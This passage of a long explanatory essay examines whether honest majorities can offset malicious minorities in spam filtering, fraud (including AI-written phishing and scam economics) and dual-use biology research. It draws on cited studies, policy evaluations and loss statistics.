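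A few researchers, some companies' investigators, and staff at banks and card networks did all this, with test purchases that cost a few tens of dollars each. Two billion Gmail users could not have done the same by reporting messages, because a spam report doesn't close a bank account. The investigators succeeded because they had found something spammers needed and could not easily replace, and because the card networks had power over it.

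McCoy and colleagues measured the effect on sellers, though, not how much spam people received. The method also depends on criminals needing customers who pay openly, so it doesn't work against a phisher who steals passwords and has no merchant account to close.

### When reports don't work

Anyone with a few hundred accounts can abuse a filter that acts on a few hundred reports. In the invented example, 300 fake users could get a competitor's newsletter blocked, and a spammer could use fake users to vouch for spam. Providers can give less weight to new accounts, or to accounts whose reports are often wrong. But because the filter counts accounts rather than people, the honest majority keeps its advantage only if it is hard for one person to run thousands of convincing accounts.

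Attackers can also keep their campaigns small. Vumetric's *Vast Majority of Phishing and Malware Campaigns Are Small-Scale and Short-Lived* (2021) summarises a study of 406,002 phishing campaigns, 91% of which targeted fewer than 1,000 people. If one recipient in 100 reports the message, such a campaign produces fewer than ten reports, most of them too late to help. About 80% of the campaigns lasted less than a week, and the researchers think this is probably because attackers keep changing them to avoid detection. A few very large campaigns may still account for much of the mail. Filters can link small campaigns that share a web address or a sender, but a message written for one person may have nothing in common with any other.

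Finally, filtering requires somebody to see the traffic. Kanich and colleagues found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective protection against spam. Few spammers targeted any one of these domains heavily, but together the domains had many users, and reports from Gmail users didn't help protect them. When someone runs an open-weight AI model on their own computer, no provider sees the traffic.

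### Has AI-written spam beaten the filters?

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam in their data. The figure was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone such as a boss or supplier. The researchers made these estimates by comparing recent malicious emails with ones sent before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written.

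Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows spam emails that look like reworded versions of each other and suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly used AI to correct their writing, not to change their strategy, and that this made spam harder to detect. The study can't show how much harder, because it included only emails that Barracuda had detected.

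Filters that rely on wording look vulnerable to AI rewriting. In a laboratory test, AI rewriting got up to 73.7% of spam messages past SpamAssassin, a free filter, while swapping words from a dictionary got at most 0.4% past. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. At that price, rewriting each of Storm's 348 million pharmacy messages would have cost about $590,000, but the messages brought in only $2,732 in sales. Spammers could instead have made a million versions for $1,700 and sent about 350 copies of each, too few for reports about any one version to help much.

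However, a central filter can check more than wording. All of those messages would still have had to come from some computer and lead to some website, and providers can pool reports about the computers and websites instead. They have long had to, because in 2008 the Storm botnet was already using templates and lists of interchangeable words to compose a different message for each address.

Google's own figures show no sign of a collapse. As of August 2026, *Email that keeps your private information safe* still claimed that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If so, up to about 10,000 spam emails a minute get through. Wen reports that the 2024 language model blocked 20% more spam than before, and that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that year's holiday season than a year earlier.

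These numbers are less informative than they look. A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam could not stop 20% more of it, so the 20% must refer to something narrower or to a larger volume of spam. The 99.9% figure has also hardly changed in a decade. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) used it too, but based it on spam making up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox, which is a different measure. If nine in ten incoming messages are spam, a filter that stops 99.9% of them still leaves an inbox that is almost 1% spam. Google also has a commercial interest in appearing successful. Still, Gmail's users would have noticed if AI-written spam had overwhelmed it.

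The warnings from 2026 are mostly about targeted messages. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) covers a report by Proofpoint, an email security company, on AI-written phishing and business email compromise that evades familiar signals. Proofpoint is promoting its own alternative, but the concern is reasonable because AI makes small campaigns much cheaper to write. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which software searched the web for each person's email address and used the results to write them a message. Personalising the messages cost very little and almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. An attacker who can do this has less need to send the same message to a million people, so other recipients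 have less chance to raise the alarm.

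## Why does fraud persist when honest people vastly outnumber fraudsters?

Fraudsters target honest people because they have money and most of them trust strangers a little, since most strangers deserve it. Anyone who joins a payment app or a dating site is therefore a possible victim as well as a possible defender. People who recognise a scam and delete it protect themselves, but the next person on the fraudster's list still has to recognise it.

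### One victim in a million

A scam breaks even when the money from its victims covers the cost of contacting everybody, including the people who ignore it. If a contact costs c and a victim yields V, the scam is profitable when the share of people who fall for it is above c/V. For example, if a contact costs $0.001 and a victim yields $1,000, a million contacts cost $1,000, and one victim covers that cost even if the other 999,999 people ignore the scam.

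Adding honest people can even make a scam worth starting. Suppose a fake trading website costs $75,000 to build, and two people in every million would fall for it. In a country of 50 million people, the fraudster spends $50,000 on messages and takes $100,000 from 100 victims, which leaves too little to pay for the website. In a country of 100 million, with twice as many honest people who are no more gullible, the fraudster spends $100,000 on messages and takes $200,000 from 200 victims, which leaves a profit of $25,000 after paying for the website.

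Defenders can spread their costs in the same way. A bank that spends $10 million a year on detecting fraud spends $10 per customer if it has a million customers and $1 if it has ten million. A large population of honest people can therefore pay for better defences, if somebody collects the money and builds them.

Fraudsters also use honest people to carry out their scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a Missouri home buyer who sent more than $1.3 million to a bank account after receiving an email with payment instructions that seemed to come from the company handling the sale. The account's owner was the victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The report says that many cryptocurrency investment scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia where victims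 of human trafficking do the work under duress. Other scams target people who have already lost money. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about "recovery" scams, which often charge victims for help in getting their money back.

### Why are most people unharmed?

If one victim in a million is enough, it is surprising that more people aren't defrauded. According to a congressional committee's report summarised in FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, online scammers have targeted nearly 75% of Americans, but about 15 million people, fewer than one in 20, became victims in 2025.

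Many people reuse passwords or protect an account with a question that an acquaintance could answer. If every person were only as safe as their weakest habit, as weakest-link models suggest, attackers should be emptying far more accounts than they do. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that they don't because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth.

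A careless person is safer when most other people are careful, because an attacker can't tell in advance who is careless and would waste time on people who won't be fooled. The careful majority provides this protection without doing anything extra.

The attacker's difficulty in picking targets also explains why some scams are so obvious. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, points out that fraudsters, like spam filters, have false positives. These are people who reply, take up hours of conversation and never pay. An absurd story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the people who do reply are more likely to pay.

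In a hypothetical case, a fraudster spends $1,000 to send a million messages and takes $1,000 from each victim. A plausible story attracts many more replies than an absurd one but only slightly more victims.

| Story | Replies | Victims | Profit if a conversation costs $20 | Profit if a conversation costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$11,000 | $8,800 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $5,000 | $6,980 |

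If each conversation costs $20, a fraudster using the plausible story loses money because he spends $20,000 talking to people, 99% of whom never pay. With the absurd story, he spends only $2,000 on conversations. A scam can therefore lose money even when it finds many victims.

Herley also finds that as victims become rarer, the number an attacker can profitably reach falls much faster. In one of his examples, making victims ten times rarer cuts the number the attacker finds by a factor of 1,000. The attacker needs to pick out likely victims very accurately, but can only learn how by finding many of them. If this is right, making the public even modestly more wary could make some scams unprofitable.

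Honest people can make fraud less profitable by wasting fraudsters' time, which some volunteers do as a hobby. In the example, 250 people who pretended to believe the absurd story would cost the fraudster $5,000 in conversations and wipe out the profit. More defenders clearly help here, and none of them needs any special skill.

### What changes when a machine does the talking?

If a language model could hold each conversation for $0.20, the same 250 volunteers would cost the fraudster only $50. The plausible story would also become more profitable than the absurd one, because it would bring in two more victims, who would have seen through the absurd story, and the 990 people who reply without paying would no longer cost much.

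Cheaper conversations also make poorer people profitable to target. If one in ten people who reply eventually pays, a fraudster who spends $20 on each conversation needs at least $200 from each victim to break even. At $0.20 a conversation, the fraudster needs only $2. Software can also make it cheaper to research each target, which Florêncio and Herley thought too expensive, by searching the web for personal details, as it did in the 7,700-person phishing experiment.

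An experiment suggests that language models are already good at the kind of conversation romance scams rely on. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Mirsky and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human operators in a week of text conversations with about 20 volunteers. The volunteers trusted the model more, and 46% of them complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams and concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over. The experiment was very small, but a model would not have to outperform people to be worth using, because it costs so much less.

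Results for single emails vary more. In September 2025 Reuters published a test in which 108 older volunteers received phishing emails written by chatbots, and about 11% clicked on a link. A year earlier, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. About 54% clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked on generic phishing. Each group had roughly 25 people, too few to show whether the AI or the experts did better, but the difference from generic phishing was too large to be chance.

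These experiments measured clicks and small favours, which are very different from handing over one's savings, and no ethical experiment could test that directly. Real losses are also hard to attribute to AI. In 2025, people who complained to the FBI mentioned AI in 22,364 cases, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved, so the true share is probably higher.

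Fraudsters who use AI to talk to a million people still need bank accounts that haven't been frozen to receive the money, and they have to move it on before anyone notices. AI helps with some of this, for example by faking the identity checks for new accounts, but banks can see payments even when they can't see the conversations that led to them.

### Are losses rising, or only reports of them?

Reported losses are rising. The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Fraud made up about $17.7 billion of this, and investment scams were the largest category. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the FTC, the American consumer regulator, puts losses at $15.9 billion from three million fraud reports. The two totals overlap because the FBI's complaints go into the FTC's database.

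UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, counts the frauds that its members confirm. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%. Losses from payments that customers did not authorise, such as purchases with stolen card details, fell by 5%, while losses from payments that fraudsters tricked customers into making rose by 19%, to £576 million.

Estimates of the full cost are far higher. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for unreported cases, it estimates fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025.

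| Source | Year | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints of internet crime |
| FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | Reports of fraud |
| FTC | 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Estimate including unreported fraud |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148.2 billion | Estimate including unreported online crime |
| UK Finance | 2025 | £1.28 billion | Cases confirmed by British payment firms |

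The large estimates depend heavily on which victims fail to report. Dividing reported losses by 4.8% would assume that someone who lost $50 is as likely to report it as someone who lost $50,000. The Consumer Federation of America bases its estimate on the FBI's figures, and its total rose by 25.8%, almost exactly as much as the FBI's. The Federation's estimate therefore adds little independent evidence about whether fraud itself is growing.

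Some of the growth could come from people becoming more willing to report. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports to the FTC rose by about 15%, but losses rose by more than a quarter, so the average loss per report went up. More reporting of the same kinds of fraud would not raise the average. The FTC says the main reason for the long-term rise is a sharp increase in people who report losing $100,000 or more. In the FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud, by contrast, complaints rose by 48% and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. Fraudsters may be going after smaller sums, or people with smaller losses may have started to report them.

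The British card figures are the best evidence here for optimism. Card fraud took 8.4p of every £100 spent in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025, so honest spending grew faster than fraud. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, partly because banks now ask customers for a one-time code before many purchases. But the number of cases reached a record, and UK Finance concludes that criminals are targeting many more people to steal the same amount. The break-even calculation would predict this when each attempt costs little, because a fraudster who gets less from each victim needs more victims.

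### Can people learn to resist?

Public warnings and training protect a person only if that person remembers the advice at the right moment. In a 2025 study of more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that training lowered the share who fell for simulated phishing by less than two percentage points. In the 15-month experiment described in *Phishing in Organizations*, employees' reports worked well for detecting phishing, but a common kind of training could even make people more likely to fall for it.

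Training works best against scams that barely make a profit, where even a small improvement may matter. If a scam needs one victim per million people to break even and two would fall for it, halving that number removes the profit. If 50 per million would fall for it, halving the number leaves the scam very profitable.

Personal warnings do much better. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were being drawn into cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that they would have lost about $226 million more without the warnings, or roughly $60,000 each. More investigators could presumably reach more people, but somebody had to identify and contact each victim, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this kind of fraud that year.

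### What one rule at the bank can do

A bank can change its payment system once and protect all its customers, including those who never read a warning. In 2020, British banks began showing customers, before a transfer goes through, whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. This helps when a criminal poses as, say, a customer's solicitor and supplies different account details. It does not help when a fraudster persuades the customer to pay them by promising to invest the money, because the name then matches.

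UK Finance's figures for payments that customers were tricked into making fit this distinction closely:

| Who received the money | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the intended payee | £220 million | £139 million |
| The payee the customer meant to pay | £201 million | £437 million |

Over those five years, banks also added warnings and better detection, and more people began shopping and investing online. Still, losses fell in the category where name checks can work and more than doubled in the one where they can't. Some of the same criminals have probably moved from the first to the second.

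Delays help with both kinds of scam, because they give the customer or the bank time to notice. Since October 2024 the law has let British banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud. In the US, recovering the money depends heavily on speed. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of it. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, because most victims complain too late or pay in ways that are harder to reverse.

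One report can also protect a stranger, as it does with spam. A month after the Missouri buyer's $1.3 million went to the fraudster's account, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The account was already frozen, and the receiving bank became suspicious and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

### Who pays when a customer is fooled?

Britain has gone further by making payment firms bear much of the loss. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the system that handles most British bank transfers. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Before this rule, a bank that let a criminal open an account usually lost nothing when victims paid into it.

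Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that losses to these authorised push payment (APP) scams were 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. The extra work cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, but this hardly mattered because the policy was meant to change how banks behave.

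The evidence that the rule caused the fall is reasonable but incomplete. The rule took effect for every firm at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on firms' own accounts of why they invested in prevention, and partly on the larger fall in losses at firms that had the most fraud before the rule. Those firms had the most to gain from improving, but firms also tend to do better after an unusually bad year. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case a simple comparison with 2023 understates the rule's effect.

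Much of the difference between the 21% fall and UK Finance's 19% rise comes from dates. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim sends the money, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which can be years later for an investment scam. Frontier finds that the two sets of figures agree once it puts them on the same basis and leaves out investment scams. But investment scams are the largest category of loss, and many victims from the rule's first year will not yet have realised that they were cheated. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the rule works against slow scams, where an inexpensive AI that can sustain a long deception would be most useful.

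There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers careless. Data from the regulator, the PSR (2026), show that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that this share has not grown. Firms can refuse only people who were particularly careless, so the measure would miss a smaller change in behaviour. Victims have clearly gained, getting back 88% of the losses that qualified for a refund in the first 18 months.

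The share is lower when losses outside the rule are included. Frontier Economics puts it at 65%, up from 54% before, with a range of 21% to 94% between firms. The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

Banks complain that they are the only companies that have to pay. By UK Finance's count, 66% of APP scams start online and another 17% by telephone or text message, so it wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost. The banks would benefit from this, but Varian's analysis of liability also supports them in some cases. It puts the fine on whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply, which would be the platform wherever removing a fake advertisement costs less than catching the payments it leads to. In one trial, sharing banks' intelligence with a major platform increased its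 detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%.

Cryptocurrency fraud is harder for rules of this kind to cover. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total. A fraudster can persuade someone to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move their savings there and then send the coins on. The British refund rule usually does not cover the first transfer, because the money goes to the victim's own account. The bank can still stop that transfer, but it has less reason to when it does not have to repay the money.

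## Can many well-meaning biologists offset a few malicious ones?

Nobody can call back a virus that has started to spread, whereas a bank can freeze a payment or refund a customer. Before a virus is released, biologists can protect people by choosing carefully what to study and publish. Afterward, they have to find vaccines and treatments, which other people have to make and deliver while the disease spreads.

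Benign biologists vastly outnumber malicious ones. A larger share of biologists than of software users are also defenders, because studying disease is a large part of biology. Most of their work is against natural disease, which kills people every year, so research that wouldn't be worth doing to protect against terrorists alone may still be worth doing.

### What did the bird flu papers do for defence?

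H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but is often fatal when it does. In *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) count 859 reported human cases and 453 deaths since 2003. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced versions that spread between laboratory animals. Research that gives a pathogen new abilities like this is called gain-of-function research.

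Both teams had a defensive purpose. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic warning signs that health authorities could watch for in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped that vaccine makers could start work before a pandemic began. An American government advisory board feared that the details would help someone build a weapon and asked the teams not to publish while it examined the risk. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months. The board later changed its mind, and journals published both papers in full that year.

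Defenders did use the results. In 2013 an outbreak in Cambodia infected 26 people and killed 14, and investigators found that many of the patients had viruses that partly matched the laboratory version. American experts flew in and the World Health Organization (WHO) organised work on a vaccine. Adam and colleagues report that the quick response may have saved at least a month in preparing a vaccine. The virus turned out not to have spread between people. No one can prove whether the response prevented a pandemic, and a vaccine that takes three to six months to produce would still have missed the peak of a fast epidemic.

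Some of the people who choose influenza vaccine strains thought gain-of-function research was useful. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), many of them at WHO influenza centres, described its role in those choices in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*. Wain-Hobson (2013) argued in *Pandemic influenza viruses* that it would neither predict a pandemic nor improve vaccines. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, lists further doubts, including that a natural pandemic strain may differ from the laboratory one and that surveillance is too weak to spot it in time. Adam and colleagues add that a warning sign learned from one strain may not apply to another. They conclude that the promised benefits had not arrived by 2017.

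So the defensive gain was real but small. As far as anyone knows, the harm that critics feared has not happened. The example is also weak evidence that having many well-meaning biologists helps, because the people who used the results were a few surveillance laboratories and vaccine developers. In principle they could have received the details privately, but participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 considered this and concluded that such a system would be too hard to set up in time.

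### Was the horsepox paper worth it?

In January 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans published a paper on how it had recreated the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Researchers believe horsepox is extinct in nature. It is not a known danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed about three in ten of those it infected. Tonix, the company that funded the work, wanted to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine.

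Critics thought the paper made smallpox easier to recreate. They also doubted that the world needed this vaccine, since another company already had a safer one in late trials. Evans replied that scientists had known for years that it could be done, and he argued that governments would not prepare until somebody showed them.

American regulators approved the rival vaccine in 2019. When mpox, another relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, health authorities used that vaccine, while Tonix had not yet begun human trials of its own vaccine. The horsepox paper therefore contributed little to defence in the first emergency where it might have helped. It may have made governments take synthetic DNA more seriously, but that is harder to measure.

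### When secrecy keeps defenders out

The best case for openness comes from a discovery that was published only in part. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and wrote that no existing antitoxin worked against it. They got permission to leave out the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that this also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When the discoverers later shared samples, other scientists disagreed about how new the toxin was and found that existing antitoxins could work against it. If more defenders had had access, they might have corrected the mistake sooner.

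Lewis and colleagues use the term information hazard for true information that could cause harm when it spreads. They suggest asking which attackers would gain from the information. If the only plausible attackers are a few governments with good scientists, they probably know the easy facts already, so publishing those facts mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy fact can be dangerous, because many of them would never have worked it out. Lewis and colleagues also consider how bad the worst case would be. They lean towards at least limited disclosure for the toxin, which might serve a terrorist but would be hard to use against a whole population, and want a stronger case for disclosing anything that could make smallpox worse.

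Their other case of this kind dates from 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some scientists thought the researchers should never have published. Others thought the paper helped defenders, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus and encouraged work on drugs. In this case, one warning was enough to prompt defensive work, however many people read it.

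Warnings about a danger can also alert people who would exploit it. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme because of American worries about bioterrorism, and that Japan concluded in the 1920s and 1930s that biological weapons must be useful because there was a treaty against them. A public fight over whether to suppress a finding, as happened with H5N1, shows everyone which finding experts consider most dangerous.

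Openness also helps defence more when a treatment could follow reasonably soon than when nobody can make a vaccine, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out about HIV.

### Fifty careful groups

All these researchers meant well, and each decided for themselves whether the benefits were worth the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous when many people can make the same decision.

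Suppose 50 well-meaning groups could each release the same piece of information, which would do more harm than good, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 50 judge correctly is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%. To bring that down to 1%, each group would have to make the mistake about once in 5,000 times instead of once in 50.

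In Bostrom and colleagues' model, unselfish and unbiased groups each estimate the value of an action with some random error, and a group goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the action's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), a single group goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups and 97% with 20.

This is almost the reverse of the wisdom of crowds. A large group's average estimate tends to be better than a small group's, but its most optimistic estimate tends to be worse. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person determines whether the action happens. The argument from numbers therefore works if benign users pool their judgement, but not if each of them can act alone.

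Voting would help a great deal. With five groups in the same model, there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead, but only a 3% chance that a majority wrongly votes to go ahead. Both figures assume the groups err independently. If they all rely on the same faulty study, voting won't prevent the error, but adding groups won't make a release more likely either.

In 1974 American scientists agreed to stop certain experiments in the new field of genetic engineering until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. The field was small then, and most of the people who could do the experiments knew each other.

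Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Much progress came from people who ignored their colleagues' disapproval, and they cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier ages may have needed more defiance because they deferred too much to authority.

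That answer is only partly convincing for science in general, but dangerous pathogens are a special case. A group can later publish a finding it wrongly kept secret, but it can't take back one it wrongly published. The Australian rabbit plague also began with a decision that couldn't be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, one of many landowners who could have released rabbits, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm.

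### Accidents and insiders

Defenders who handle live pathogens can also start the outbreaks they want to prevent. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* attributes the 1977 influenza epidemic, caused by a strain from the 1950s, to Soviet vaccine trials or an escape from a laboratory. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic was over, six researchers in three laboratories caught the virus at work. In 2015, the American military found that it had been shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. It had sent 575 of these shipments to eight countries over a decade. In 1978, the year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer.

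As a rough illustration, suppose each laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens has a 1 in 500 chance per year (an invented figure) of starting an outbreak. With five such laboratories, the chance of at least one outbreak in 20 years is 18%. With 50, it is 86%. Better training and buildings would lower the risk per laboratory, but if there were ten times as many laboratories, each would have to be ten times safer to keep the total risk the same. Most biologists, such as those who study heart disease or design antibodies on a computer, add nothing to the risk of an escape.

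In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

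If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker worked in biodefence and had skills and access that very few outsiders had. After the attacks, the US government spent billions on biodefence, and many more people gained access to dangerous pathogens. This increased the number of defenders, but also the number of people who could carry out a similar attack.

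Defenders also did well after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Doctors offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores, and scientists outside the government helped trace the anthrax. But the drugs were already in stock, and because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, the authorities had time to find the people at risk.

### Should one body decide for everyone?

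The American government has tried to take some of these decisions away from individual laboratories. It issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and a stricter one was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadline had passed without a replacement.

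The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that could make a pathogen significantly more dangerous or that recreates an extinct one. Work that might fall under the ban goes to a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants for up to five years.

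In theory this is a good way to lift the unilateralist's curse, because one body decides instead of 50 groups. But while the ban would have applied to the H5N1 research, which the American government funded, it would not have stopped the horsepox research, which a company funded and Canadians carried out. Universities that take federal money must report risky projects with other funding, but forbidding private work would need a new law. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that national rules create the same problem among countries, since the country most optimistic about an experiment will allow it.

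Too many vetoes can also do damage. Under the new policy, the researcher, the university, the funding agency and the review body must all agree to a project. If each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a useful project, together they would stop about 34% of useful projects.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research to "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) mentions 40 projects that the government had already suspended in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy's wording is so vague that it could prove too lax or too severe.

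Government agencies had until 17 November to explain how they would apply the policy. That month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still told them to wait for guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that suspended projects stay suspended until that guidance is issued. The policy has stopped some defensive work, but it is too early to tell how much danger it has prevented.

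Checking orders for synthetic DNA would interfere less with research. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for these checks to be compulsory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Harvard Medical School notes that from July 2027 NIH-funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Zuckerberg favours this kind of control on materials, and it doesn't depend on how many biologists are honest.

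### One good vaccine is enough to start

Once a disease is spreading, it helps to have many teams looking for a vaccine. The covid virus's genome, sequenced by Chinese scientists, became public on 11 January 2020, and by the end of the year teams around the world had more than 200 vaccine candidates. Many failed. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine because it gave some people false positives on HIV tests. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates. But Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome became public, and others soon followed.

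This was an example of the best-shot rule, and a success for a large field of well-meaning researchers. It also depended on earlier work by people who could not have known which virus was coming. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS epidemic of 2003, and others had spent decades on the mRNA method that Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna used. Moderna gave its first trial dose 65 days after the virus's genome was published. Testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective took most of the remaining time.

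HIV has been a harder problem. Scientists identified the virus in 1983, and the next year the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, after work by many teams and several large failed trials, there is still no licensed vaccine. Adding teams can't help much if they all run into the same obstacle. But researchers have found other remedies. Drugs now let people with HIV live about as long as others, and in a 2024 trial in Africa, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received a twice-yearly preventive injection became infected.

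### Every region counts

A vaccine has to reach people to protect them, and getting it to them is a much bigger job than discovering it. By the end of 2021, well over half of the world's population had received a covid vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. More vaccine researchers in Boston or Oxford would not have closed that gap. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, and that they would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each of those countries had reached the target of vaccinating a fifth of its people.

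People also have to accept the vaccine. If each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, about two-thirds of people need to be immune before an epidemic shrinks. Immunity can be far below that level in some places even when the national average is above it. In 2025, a measles outbreak in Texas infected more than 700 people and killed two children. It started in a community where many parents had refused the vaccine, which had existed since 1963.

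The great success against infectious disease was the eradication of smallpox. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but smallpox was still infecting more than ten million people a year when the WHO stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Although the discovery needed only one doctor, eradication needed a very large number of people, including more than 100,000 health workers who searched for cases from house to house in India. Villagers reported cases, sometimes for a reward, and health workers then vaccinated the patients' contacts instead of trying to reach everybody.

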